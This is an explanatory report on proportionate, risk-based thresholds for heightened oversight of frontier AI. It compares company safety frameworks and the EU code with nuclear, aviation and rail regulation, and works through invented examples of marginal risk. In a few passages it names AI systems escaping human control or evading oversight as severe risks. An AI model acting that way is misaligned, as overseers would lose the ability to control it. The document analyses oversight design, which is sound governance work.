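# Setting proportionate, risk-based thresholds for heightened oversight of AI systems

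## What a threshold is, and the terms needed to discuss one

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, a threshold is a value, chosen in advance, at which the treatment of an AI system changes. Developers carry out only their routine checks until a system reaches the threshold, after which someone must do more, such as run extra tests, bring in outside reviewers, ask a regulator for approval, or pause. This additional scrutiny is called heightened oversight.

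Most thresholds under discussion concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers and governments worry that such models could help people acquire biological weapons or attack infrastructure, or could escape human control. They also expect large benefits from the same models, so a threshold that stops or delays harmless ones would also prevent or delay some of those benefits.

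Older industries have used thresholds for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation rule that a failure which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. There is no agreed comparable figure for AI, chiefly because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, so much of the subject concerns ways to manage without one.

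### Risk, and the part of it that a system adds

Risk means the likelihood and severity of a defined harm over a stated period. It does not include benefits, which are considered later, when someone decides how much risk to accept.

Two risk thresholds can be compared directly only if they cover the same harms over the same period. US regulators of rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Although the number more than tripled, the total barely changed, because the old limits added up to 90 in a million. Aviation counts risk per flight-hour and the nuclear industry per reactor-year, so their figures must be converted before they can be compared. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a period of twelve months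 would fit the business cycle, but they point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop and would then fall outside that period.

Many of the harms that people fear from AI already happen, or could happen, without it. Criminals attacked hospitals and power grids before language models existed. A rule that charged a new model with the whole of that risk would condemn every model, including the harmless ones. Hence the distinction between baseline risk, which is the risk that would exist without the system or change under review, and marginal risk, which is the difference the system makes:

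marginal risk = risk with the system − baseline risk

The allowed increase is the largest marginal risk that a rule lets a system add. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating limits in terms of marginal risk wherever AI worsens an existing danger. Where AI creates a new danger, such as a system acting on its own outside human control, the baseline is zero, so the marginal risk equals the total risk.

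Marginal risk depends on the baseline chosen for comparison. "Without the system" could mean a world with no current AI, a world with competitors' models, or a world that also contains the developer's own earlier models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers use different baselines, so two companies can report a small marginal risk and mean different things by it. A figure for marginal risk is therefore incomplete unless its author states the baseline.

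### An invented case: a baseline of 1% a year

The arithmetic in this and later sections uses an example with invented numbers. Suppose a regulator defines a severe event as an attack that kills more than 1,000 people in one country. Experts put its probability at 1% a year without a new model, and the regulator decides that the model may add at most a tenth of that. The allowed increase is then 0.1 percentage points, from 1% to 1.1% a year. Real baselines are far harder to estimate than this example suggests.

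People might correctly describe this rule as allowing "10% more risk", but that phrase is easily mistaken for "10 percentage points more risk", which would let the probability rise to 11%. The table shows both readings and, for each, the chance of at least one such event in ten years, assuming the years are independent.

| Case | Probability per year | Marginal risk per year | Chance of an event in ten years |
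|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no new model | 1% | none | 9.6% |
| "10% more risk" | 1.1% | 0.1 percentage points | 10.5% |
| "10 percentage points more risk" | 11% | 10 percentage points | 68.8% |

The two allowed increases differ by a factor of 100. Under the stricter reading, the model raises the chance of the event within ten years by about one percentage point, which no one could detect from the record of events. Under the looser reading, an event that was unlikely within ten years becomes more likely than not.

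The factor of a hundred comes from the baseline. A relative rule that allows a share *r* of a baseline *B* permits an increase of *r* × *B*, while the same number read as an absolute increase permits *r*. The absolute increase is 1/*B* times as large, or 100 times when *B* is 1%. Confusing the two would produce a tenfold error with a baseline of 10% and a ten-thousandfold error with a baseline of 0.01%. The error is therefore largest for very rare events, which are the ones that thresholds for frontier AI mostly address.

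Koessler and colleagues advise stating increases in absolute terms for a related reason: 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. A relative rule is lenient towards common harms and strict towards rare ones, whatever their severity. It fails when the baseline is zero, because any percentage of zero is zero. The invented rule avoids some of this trouble because the regulator uses the baseline only once, to derive the limit, and then states the limit as 0.1 percentage points a year.

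### Starting closer scrutiny, or forbidding the next step

Regulators and companies use thresholds to decide which systems deserve a closer look, and also to decide whether a developer may train a system further or release it. These two purposes are easy to confuse.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how the forum's members, the large American developers, combine the two. A company first tests whether a model has abilities that could enable extreme harm if the company released it without further safeguards. Such an ability is a reason for more rigorous assessment, and perhaps for stronger security, but it does not prove that harm will follow. If the model has such abilities, and only then, the company asks whether release or further training would be acceptable given the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after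 safeguards are in place.

In the invented case, a model that anyone could use freely would add 0.4 percentage points of risk a year, four times the allowed increase. The developer then adds filters and checks on users that remove four-fifths of the added risk, leaving 0.08 points. The residual risk is 1.08% a year, so the model passes. Without the closer look, nobody would have known that the filters were necessary.

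The trigger is the measured value at which heightened oversight begins. There are good reasons to set it well below the limit it protects. The regulator in the example might call for outside testing of any model whose estimated addition, before safeguards, exceeds 0.02 points, a fifth of the limit. A false alarm at the trigger leads to some weeks of testing, while a false alarm at the limit means losing the whole product and whatever good it would have done. And if a dangerous model measures below the trigger, nobody will compare it with the limit.

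Crossing a threshold can trigger several responses short of an outright ban. Koessler and colleagues describe industries that use two risk thresholds. An activity is banned above the upper threshold, allowed without further measures below the lower one, and allowed on conditions in between. For AI, they suggest, those conditions might include telling the board of directors or the regulator, with or without giving them a veto, or commissioning in-depth tests that outsiders help to run.

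### Three things to measure

A threshold also needs a metric. Koessler and colleagues distinguish between training compute, capability and risk, and give each a different purpose.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A developer can forecast it before training starts and measure it easily afterwards. It is only loosely linked to harm, because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use it only as an initial filter, to pick out models for further scrutiny and some precautions such as better security, and not to decide whether a model may go ahead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes much the same view in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which warns that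 a compute filter can miss small models with harmful abilities and overload evaluators with large models that have none. A threshold set on a measure like compute, which is available early and easy to measure, is called a screening threshold.

Capability is what a model can do, as far as tests reveal it. A careless tester will miss abilities that a determined user would find, so testers try to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model is judged to need further safeguards or review, such as the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Koessler and colleagues make capability the key trigger for additional safety measures, including fast ones such as a pause. But capability is still a proxy for harm, which also depends on how many malicious people want to use the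 ability, what other resources they have, and how well prepared society is.

The third metric is risk itself. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm, such as the 0.1 percentage points in the invented case. Koessler and colleagues consider this the ideal measure in theory but an immature one in practice. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions until risk estimates improve.

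The middle step is necessary because no test of a model can directly measure a change in the probability of the severe event, such as 0.07 percentage points a year. Testers can find out whether the model corrects a novice's mistakes in a laboratory protocol, or whether it can break into a simulated network. Someone then has to infer from that result how much the probability changes, and the inference depends on many uncertain quantities. With a capability threshold, experts make that inference once, in advance, and testers afterwards only have to check whether a model has the ability. The drawback is that an error in the inference carries over to every later model.

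Developers use the term "risk threshold" inconsistently. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI used "risk thresholds" for levels defined by what models can do. Under Meta's definition, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a model reaches the "critical" risk threshold if it would "uniquely enable" one of the company's threat scenarios. Meta defines the lower levels by uplift, the factor by which a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise use. None of these definitions includes a probability of harm, so none is a risk threshold in the sense used here.

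### What "proportionate" asks for

In a proportionate system of oversight, scrutiny grows with the risk, and systems that add almost no risk carry almost no burden. The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary means of complying with the EU's AI Act, adopts this principle. Developers who sign the code accept in its *Safety & Security Chapter* that the degree of scrutiny, particularly the detail of documentation and reporting, should be proportionate to the risk at each point in a model's life.

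Deciding how much scrutiny a model needs requires some knowledge of its risk, and getting that knowledge takes scrutiny. The practical answer is to start with a light check and examine the model thoroughly only when that check gives cause. Signatories of the code run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they define by measures such as elapsed time, training compute or the number of people with access. If the results are worrying, they widen or deepen the assessment. They also carry out a full assessment before placing a model on the market, whatever the lighter tests have found. When they judge whether the risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin, partly because the tests may have failed to bring out the model's full capabilities and partly because users may get round the safeguards.

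The code also relaxes some requirements for models that add little risk. If a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, its developer need not give independent evaluators free access to it or publish a summary of its report on it. The speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of one model, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that the largest, Opus, is safe, and applies similar safeguards to the other two, very little specific work remains for them. Another exemption is explicitly based on marginal risk. The code's security requirements do not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain nothing that wasn't already available for free.

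Developers have a commercial interest in avoiding undue burdens on lower-risk models, which is one half of proportionality, and their writing reflects that interest. Meta says its approach manages catastrophic risk "without unduly hindering innovation of models that do not pose catastrophic risks". The aim is reasonable, but achieving it requires a way to tell which models pose such risks.

### How thresholds entered AI policy

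Anthropic and OpenAI published the first company frameworks with thresholds in late 2023. The idea became international policy at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. On 21 May the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the commitments in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. More organisations joined later.

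In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, the companies voluntarily committed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also promised to monitor how close a model comes to such a threshold and to explain how they chose it. They would continue development and deployment only if they judged that residual risk would stay below the threshold, and "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model at all. The commitments therefore use thresholds for both purposes, early monitoring and prohibition.

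A day later, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, technology secretary Michelle Donelan said that companies would set the levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together on the levels at which risks become severe. The governments said that severe risks could come from a model's ability to meaningfully help non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, or to evade human oversight.

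Companies quickly published frameworks after signing the commitments, and by June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum counted more than a dozen developers that had done so. But the commitments left the hardest choices to the companies. A company may define its thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or deployment setting. The commitments do not give a figure for intolerable risk or specify whether a company should count the total risk or only the risk its own model adds.

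## How nuclear regulators derive small allowed increases in risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors, has published numerical answers to the questions that the Seoul commitments left open. It expects a reactor to add very little to the risks that people living nearby already face, and any one change to a reactor to add only a small part of that increase.

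### From everyday risks to a goal for reactors

Before 1975 nobody had a method for calculating the risk of a whole reactor. Regulators imagined severe accidents, required designs that could withstand them with generous margins, and never stated how much risk remained. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, describes what followed. In 1979, shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant, the agency's own advisory committee asked for explicit goals. The Commission settled on them in 1986. It stated in words that nobody should bear a significant additional risk to life and health from a nuclear plant, and then gave two numbers to measure this by:

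- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Both are allowed increases over a stated baseline. The Commission chose the 0.1% figure by judgement. It thought this low enough that people living nearby would have "no special concern due to the plant's proximity", and added that a somewhat larger risk would not necessarily be significant.

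### Two substitutes that engineers can calculate

To compare a reactor with these goals directly, an analyst would have to model how radioactive material would spread outside the building and estimate how many people it would kill. Each step adds uncertainty, so the NRC instead uses the frequencies of two earlier events. Core damage frequency is how often, on average, an accident would severely damage the reactor's fuel. Large early release frequency is how often radioactive material would escape rapidly, before emergency measures could protect people nearby. Operators estimate both with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that lists the ways an accident could unfold and calculates how often each would happen.

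The guideline for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, or 100 per million reactor-years. The guideline for a large early release is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, or 10 per million. The table connects these guidelines to the goals. Its goal figures come from a method for newer reactors that the NRC endorsed in 2020, and its first and last rows are calculated by dividing figures from the other rows.

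| | Prompt death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Background risk per person per year | 500 in a million | 2,000 in a million |
| Goal: 0.1% of the background | 0.5 in a million | 2 in a million |
| Substitute measure | Large early release | Core damage |
| Guideline per million reactor-years | 10 | 100 |
| Highest chance of death per event that still meets the goal | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 |

The last row shows that the core damage guideline can substitute for the cancer goal only if a core damage accident would give the average person within ten miles no more than a 1 in 50 chance of fatal cancer.

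The NRC's history suggests that the two guidelines were only partly derived from the safety goals, although the NRC describes both that way. The figure for core damage is older than the final goals. The advisory committee proposed it in 1980, and an industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, proposed it again in 1981, arguing that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island should then happen only once in several decades. The Commission put the figure in its drafts, left it out of the 1986 policy, and in 1990 called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". The release guideline is more closely connected to the goals. In 1997 NRC staff used existing risk assessments to estimate how rare a large early release must be for a plant to meet the goal for prompt deaths.

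One attempt at a substitute failed. The 1986 policy also suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, and staff spent years trying to define the term. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make this guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the goals it was meant to serve, and the Commission ended the work. The advisory committee had warned that a lower-level target should not be so conservative that it amounts to a new policy. Someone who picks a round number for a measurable event can tighten or loosen the original goal a hundredfold without noticing.

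### The allowed increase for one change

Operators often want to alter a plant after it is licensed, for example by testing a valve less often or running longer while a backup system is under repair. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how the agency judges such requests. It contains a chart with the plant's present core damage frequency on the horizontal axis and the proposed increase on the vertical axis. A second chart does the same for the frequency of large early releases, and a change should satisfy both.

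| Increase in core damage frequency, per million reactor-years | Increase in large early release frequency, per million reactor-years | The NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 0.1 | Considers the change without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Considers it only if the operator reasonably shows that the totals are below 100 and 10 |
| Above 10 | Above 1 | Does not normally consider it |

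A change that clearly reduces both frequencies passes this part of the review. Even in the lowest band, the NRC wants the operator to look for ways to reduce a plant's core damage frequency if there are signs that it is well above 100.

The steps of 1 and 10 are 1% and 10% of the ceiling of 100, not of the plant's current risk. A plant at 5 and a plant at 85 could each add 9, which would nearly triple the first plant's risk but raise the second's by about a tenth. Fixed steps are still better than letting each plant add 10% of its own risk, which would give the most dangerous plants the largest allowances. However, they let a very safe plant give up much of its advantage in a single approved change. This problem grows as designs improve, because risk estimates for new reactors are at least ten times lower than those for the reactors now operating.

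The allowed increases are tiny when expressed in the terms of the original goals. If a core damage accident gave people within ten miles the full 1 in 50 chance of fatal cancer, raising the yearly chance of such an accident by 10 in a million would add 0.2 in a million to their yearly risk of fatal cancer, or one ten-thousandth of the background risk.

The smallest step exists partly for practical reasons. Under the draft guide of 1997, a plant above the ceiling could make only changes that kept its risk the same or lowered it. Operators objected that the ceiling was much stricter than the safety goals, and that it discouraged them from measuring risk fully, because a plant that added earthquakes, fires and shutdown periods to its assessment might exceed it. *Final Regulatory Guidance on Risk-Informed Regulation* (Callan, 1997) gave the commissioners the staff's response. The staff kept the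 ceiling but proposed to allow very small increases whatever the plant's total risk. They argued that 1 in a million was about the limit of what the models could resolve, since minor choices in the calculation could easily move the result by more than that. A ban on any increase would have been unenforceable, because nobody could tell a neutral change from one that slightly raised risk.

The lowest threshold is roughly the point below which differences in risk are too small to estimate meaningfully. The staff thought that they and the operators had been spending a great deal of effort on differences smaller than that.

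### One change, from request to decision

Suppose an operator wants more time to repair an emergency diesel generator, which supplies power to the cooling systems if the grid fails. (The figures are invented.) The plant may currently run for 3 days without the generator, and the operator asks for 14. According to its risk assessment, core damage frequency is 20 per million reactor-years while the generator works and 100 while it is out of service. If one long repair a year uses up the whole allowance, the change adds 11 days at the higher rate:

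(100 − 20) × 11/365 ≈ 2.4 per million reactor-years

This falls in the middle band, so the operator has to show that the plant's total is below 100. The total rises from about 20.7 to 23.1, well within that limit. For large early releases, suppose the frequency is 2 with the generator and 6 without it. The increase is 4 × 11/365, or about 0.12, just above the boundary of 0.1. The total is about 2.2, below the ceiling of 10.

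The operator could keep the 14-day request and supply the extra analysis, or ask for 7 days instead. That would add only 4 days, and the increases would fall to about 0.9 and 0.04, both in the lowest band. The operator could also promise to bring in a portable generator during every long repair, in which case the risk assessment should include that generator.

To be approved, the change must also satisfy the guide's four other principles. It must comply with existing regulations (unless the operator is asking for an exemption), keep sufficient safety margins, and remain consistent with defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection in case one fails. The operator must also monitor the effects afterwards. For the generator, reviewers would ask what else could power the pumps, and whether the plant now relied on staff remembering a procedure where it used to rely on equipment.

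The NRC acknowledges that it could, in theory, have let operators drop every measure not needed for "adequate protection", the standard the law requires. It chose to allow only small increases in risk because the estimates are uncertain and because new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry.

### Why the boundaries are blurred

The guide's numbers are indicative. Its charts shade gradually from one region to the next, and it describes the lines between them as "intentionally blurry". An operator whose change falls slightly above a line can argue that the calculation was too pessimistic, or that the change has benefits the model does not count. The NRC can also reject a change that falls slightly below a line.

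The models are not precise enough to justify sharp boundaries. In the generator example, 0.12 and 0.09 fall on opposite sides of a boundary, but a different assumption about the reliability of one pump could turn either figure into the other. An error is most likely to change the decision when the result is near a boundary, so the NRC asks for more detail as a result approaches one. The operator must then explain which accident sequences contribute most to the figure, how realistically it has modelled them, and whether it could get the same benefit with a smaller increase in risk. For a result far below the boundary, a simple worst-case calculation may be enough.

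The NRC allows this flexibility only when its own staff decide. Operators who may approve changes themselves must treat the guidelines as firm limits and refer any change that exceeds them to the agency. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter dated 24 July, discusses a proposal to add numerical risk limits to the rule that governs changes made without prior approval. An operator could then make a change if it added less than 0.5 per million reactor-years to core damage frequency and less than 0.05 to large early release frequency, and if the cumulative totals stayed below 100 and 10. The limits on each change are half the lowest step in the guide. The committee supported the rulemaking in general but warned that removing prescriptive requirements must not introduce new vulnerabilities.

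### Small changes that add up

Ten changes that each add 0.9 per million reactor-years would all fall in the lowest band, but together they would add 9, close to the most the NRC would normally consider in one request. Under the guide, operators should therefore keep their risk assessment up to date with past changes. Each new request should list any approved or pending changes not yet in the assessment, with the calculated effect of each. Operators may also list past changes that reduced risk. When a result is near a boundary, reviewers look at the plant's whole history and whether its risk is rising or falling.

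Operators can bundle several changes into one request, so that improvements offset increases in risk, but the guide restricts such trades. An operator should not offset a higher risk from a fairly likely event, such as a burst tube in a steam generator, with a lower risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. The net change in risk might look acceptable even though the plant had become more vulnerable to the more likely accident.

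The guide sets no separate numerical limit on the sum of very small increases. The main protection is the ceiling on the plant's total risk, but an operator whose increase falls in the lowest band does not have to calculate that total. Tracking the accumulation therefore depends on reviewers noticing a trend.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

The guide separates three reasons why a calculated risk may be wrong. The first, parameter uncertainty, concerns the numbers that go into the model, such as how often a pump fails to start. Analysts give each number a range of plausible values, and a computer uses these ranges to calculate a distribution for the risk. The NRC compares the mean of that distribution with the guideline. Callan defended this choice by saying that the Commission intended its safety goals to be compared with means. In typical assessments the mean was higher than 70 to 80% of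 the distribution, so using it was already somewhat cautious. Staff had considered asking for 95% confidence, but the extreme ends of such distributions are partly arbitrary, and a high percentile could give false reassurance.

Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about how something works, such as how operators behave in an emergency or how a seal performs once it loses cooling. Averaging rival theories can hide the disagreement, so the guide recommends a sensitivity study instead. The analyst swaps in a reasonable alternative assumption and checks whether the proposed change still falls in the same region. If it does not, the operator may need extra safeguards or closer monitoring.

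Completeness uncertainty is the hardest to handle, because it comes from whatever the model leaves out. Sometimes a method exists but the analyst has not applied it, for instance to accidents during shutdown. The operator can then extend the analysis, accept a stricter limit, or design the change so that it does not affect the missing parts. In other cases, analysts still have no method. The guide's example is the influence of a plant's management and organisation. The Commission's 1983 policy left out sabotage because the Commission had no basis for measuring the risk. The same omission would matter far more for AI, where much of the feared harm is deliberate.

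Defence in depth is the main answer to completeness uncertainty because extra layers of protection, unlike better estimates of foreseen failures, can help against a failure that nobody foresaw. The guide also recommends phasing in a change when the uncertainty is large, so that any unexpected effect appears at a small scale first.

### When inspectors find a fault

Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers changes that an operator proposes in advance. For faults found later, the NRC has used the Reactor Oversight Process since 2000. Every plant receives baseline inspections. When inspectors find a failing, they estimate how much it raised the risk and assign it a colour based on that estimate. Each boundary between colours is ten times higher than the one below it.

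| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency, per million reactor-years | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 | The operator corrects the fault under routine inspection |
| White | 1 to 10 | An additional inspection of the cause |
| Yellow | 10 to 100 | A broader inspection of that area of performance |
| Red | Above 100 | An extensive inspection of the plant, with senior NRC managers involved |

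The boundaries for large early releases are ten times lower. Some failings, such as those in emergency planning, do not fit a risk model, and inspectors grade them by other criteria.

The estimate depends on how long the fault lasted. If the generator in the earlier example had been unable to start for 30 days before anyone noticed, the increase would be 80 × 30/365, or about 6.6, which is white. After 60 days it would be about 13, which is yellow. The same defect brings a heavier response if the operator takes longer to find it. A white finding brings more inspectors but does not shut the reactor down. The inspectors may find that the cause was trivial or that it affects other equipment too.

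The NRC has recently reduced the routine part of this scheme. On 25 March 2026, the commissioners voted for a leaner framework which, together with other changes, cuts baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Inspectors will also document fewer findings of very low significance. The agency is eliminating some inspection procedures and transferring their risk-significant parts (American Nuclear Society, *NRC adopts ROP updates*, 2026). The NRC staff's proposals dealt only with baseline inspections and the criteria for documenting a finding, which suggests that the colour boundaries have not changed. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects the changes to take effect in the next inspection cycle (*Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026).

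The agency justifies the changes by saying that plants have performed better since 2000 and that some inspections used many hours and found very little. This argument from proportionality is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. An inspection may find little because operators prepare for it. The absence of a meltdown is also weak evidence, because about a hundred reactors running for 25 years make only 2,500 reactor-years. Even if every plant had been at the ceiling of 100 per million reactor-years, the expected number of core damage accidents would have been 0.25. The changes also followed a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens, so safety data were not the only reason for them. The NRC has told its staff to assess the cumulative effects, with a target date of December 2028.

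### Britain's two limits and aviation's one in a billion

British safety regulators also set numerical limits, but on the total risk a person bears from an industrial site. For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is normally unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, whereas an American operator has room for a small increase. The NRC's advisory committee proposed a similar pair of limits in 1980, but the Commission did not adopt them. Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to each type of catastrophic failure in an aircraft's systems. European guidance derives it from past accidents. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them,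 or one in ten million flight-hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic system failures, and divided that rate by a hundred. Like the NRC's figures, the limit depends on both a measured baseline and a rough assumption.

### Whether core damage frequency measures the right thing

Core damage frequency counts accidents regardless of their size. Three Mile Island, which released little radioactivity, and Chernobyl, which contaminated a large region, would each count as one event. Adding the release frequency helps, but that measure mainly concerns prompt deaths, and neither measure covers land that people can no longer live on. In 1997, NRC staff acknowledged that Chernobyl had shown land contamination to be a major consequence for society and that the agency had no goal for it. In 2000, they advised against adding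 a numerical goal because the tools for estimating such damage were too weak.

The question returned after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Most of the advisory committee wanted the agency to explore changing its framework, while three members preferred to update the existing guidance on costs and benefits. In 2013 the Commission chose to update the guidance, holding that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory standing as the protection of public health and safety. This position is coherent, but it does not resolve the complaint that a plant can meet both frequency thresholds and still pose a serious risk of displacing a city's population.

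New reactor designs have made the problem harder to avoid, because measures designed for water-cooled reactors do not always suit other technologies. In 2020 the NRC endorsed a method for advanced reactors that plots how often each kind of accident would happen against the radiation dose at the edge of the site, so it counts size as well as frequency. The NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2026) endorses a companion procedure for judging changes at plants that use this method. In August 2026 the agency also asked for comments on a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), which describes acceptable ways to develop broader risk measures and set objectives for them.

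## Choosing the baseline for AI and counting increases that add up

The NRC could take its baseline from statistics on deaths from accidents and cancer, which a new reactor hardly changes. AI has no such steady baseline, because every new model adds to the tools that attackers and everyone else can use. The risk "without the system" therefore depends on the date and on which other systems the assessor counts as already present.

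### Five baselines

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes several baselines for frontier AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) uses a simpler division into two types. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The table combines the two accounts.

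| Baseline | What the assessor compares the new model with | What moves the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance | People doing the same task | Very little |
| The world before modern AI | The tools of a fixed date, such as 2023 | Nothing |
| The world with today's models | Everything already available | Any developer's release |
| The developer's previous model | An earlier version | The developer's own releases |
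| A competitor's model | A rival product and its safeguards | The competitor's decisions |

Human performance, unlike the other baselines, measures ability rather than risk. A model that matches a skilled virologist adds much more danger if attackers could not already hire one. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons therefore combines a human baseline with a dated one. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of a small number of leading specialists (the policy suggests hundreds). The dated baseline comes from a footnote, which explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

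Researchers who try to quantify risk also tend to use a world without AI as their baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers scenarios that range from phishing to espionage by capable states. For each, it estimates the risk if attackers make no significant use of AI and the risk if all of them use it fully, and takes the difference as the marginal risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks such estimates into parts, including how often attackers try, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does.

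This baseline doesn't change, but it gets harder to observe. Attackers now use AI, so recent crime figures no longer show what would happen without it. The same problem affects experiments that test whether a model helps people with dangerous tasks. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these tests typically compare the model's output with what people could find by searching the internet. Search engines now show AI-written answers, so the search baseline includes help from AI unless testers exclude those answers. A fixed date also ignores changes unrelated to AI, such as cheaper laboratory equipment or better vaccines. The Frontier Model Forum considers this a disadvantage of fixed baselines.

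### At least as safe as what came before

When an AI system takes over an existing job, the obvious baseline is whatever did the job before. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose a framework for this comparison in *MARIA*. They point out that evaluating a system usually requires correct answers to check it against, which are often missing because outcomes arrive late, cannot be known or cost too much to collect. The old process may never have passed such a check either, since people often consider long-standing systems safe by convention.

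European transport regulation contains a well-known rule of this type called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". A new system must be no more dangerous overall than the existing state of the art, so a new metro line could have somewhat riskier platforms if safer signalling made up for them. The standard tightens over time because each safer system becomes the state of the art for the next.

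The rule works well for trains because a new train usually replaces an old one. If both are equally safe, the total risk stays the same. But a new AI model usually joins the models already in use, some of which anyone can keep running indefinitely. Twenty equally safe models could cause twenty times as many accidents as one, if each had its own users.

The EU's code of practice also uses comparison to save effort. It relaxes some requirements for models "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This would make less sense if a model that qualified by comparison could then serve as the reference for the next. Suppose a model can be 2% riskier than its reference and still count as "similarly safe". Over a chain of twenty such comparisons, risk could rise by 49% (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49) without anyone repeating the full assessment. If all twenty models are instead compared with one fully assessed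 model, none can be more than 2% riskier than that model.

The baseline might also be a competitor's model. The code's security exemption already uses a comparison with models anyone can download, but Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether developers may make such comparisons for safeguards against misuse and accidents.

### What companies allow themselves

Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies do not consistently specify which baseline they use. A company can also use two baselines at once. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in mid-2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge how dangerous a model was before safeguards, but reserved the right to reconsider which safeguards it required in light of what competitors did.

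GovAI's brief is about that second comparison. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company and date of framework | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" | Might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
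| OpenAI, April 2025 | "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" | May adjust its safeguards, on this condition and others, if a rival's equally dangerous model lacks comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" | May relax security for a model without such capabilities if the other models have weaker security |
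| Meta, February 2025 | "would not occur without this particular model" | Puts a model at the highest risk level only if this is true of a threat scenario |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "currently available open-weights models" | Considers what a model adds to these and to other available tools |
| Amazon, February 2025 | "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | Asks whether a model offers material help beyond these, which might include other models |

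The clauses differ a good deal in strength. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, announce the adjustment, remain more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. Meta's definition has no comparable conditions. Read literally, it would keep two equally dangerous models from different companies out of the highest level, because any threat scenario that one model made possible could also occur using the other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition.

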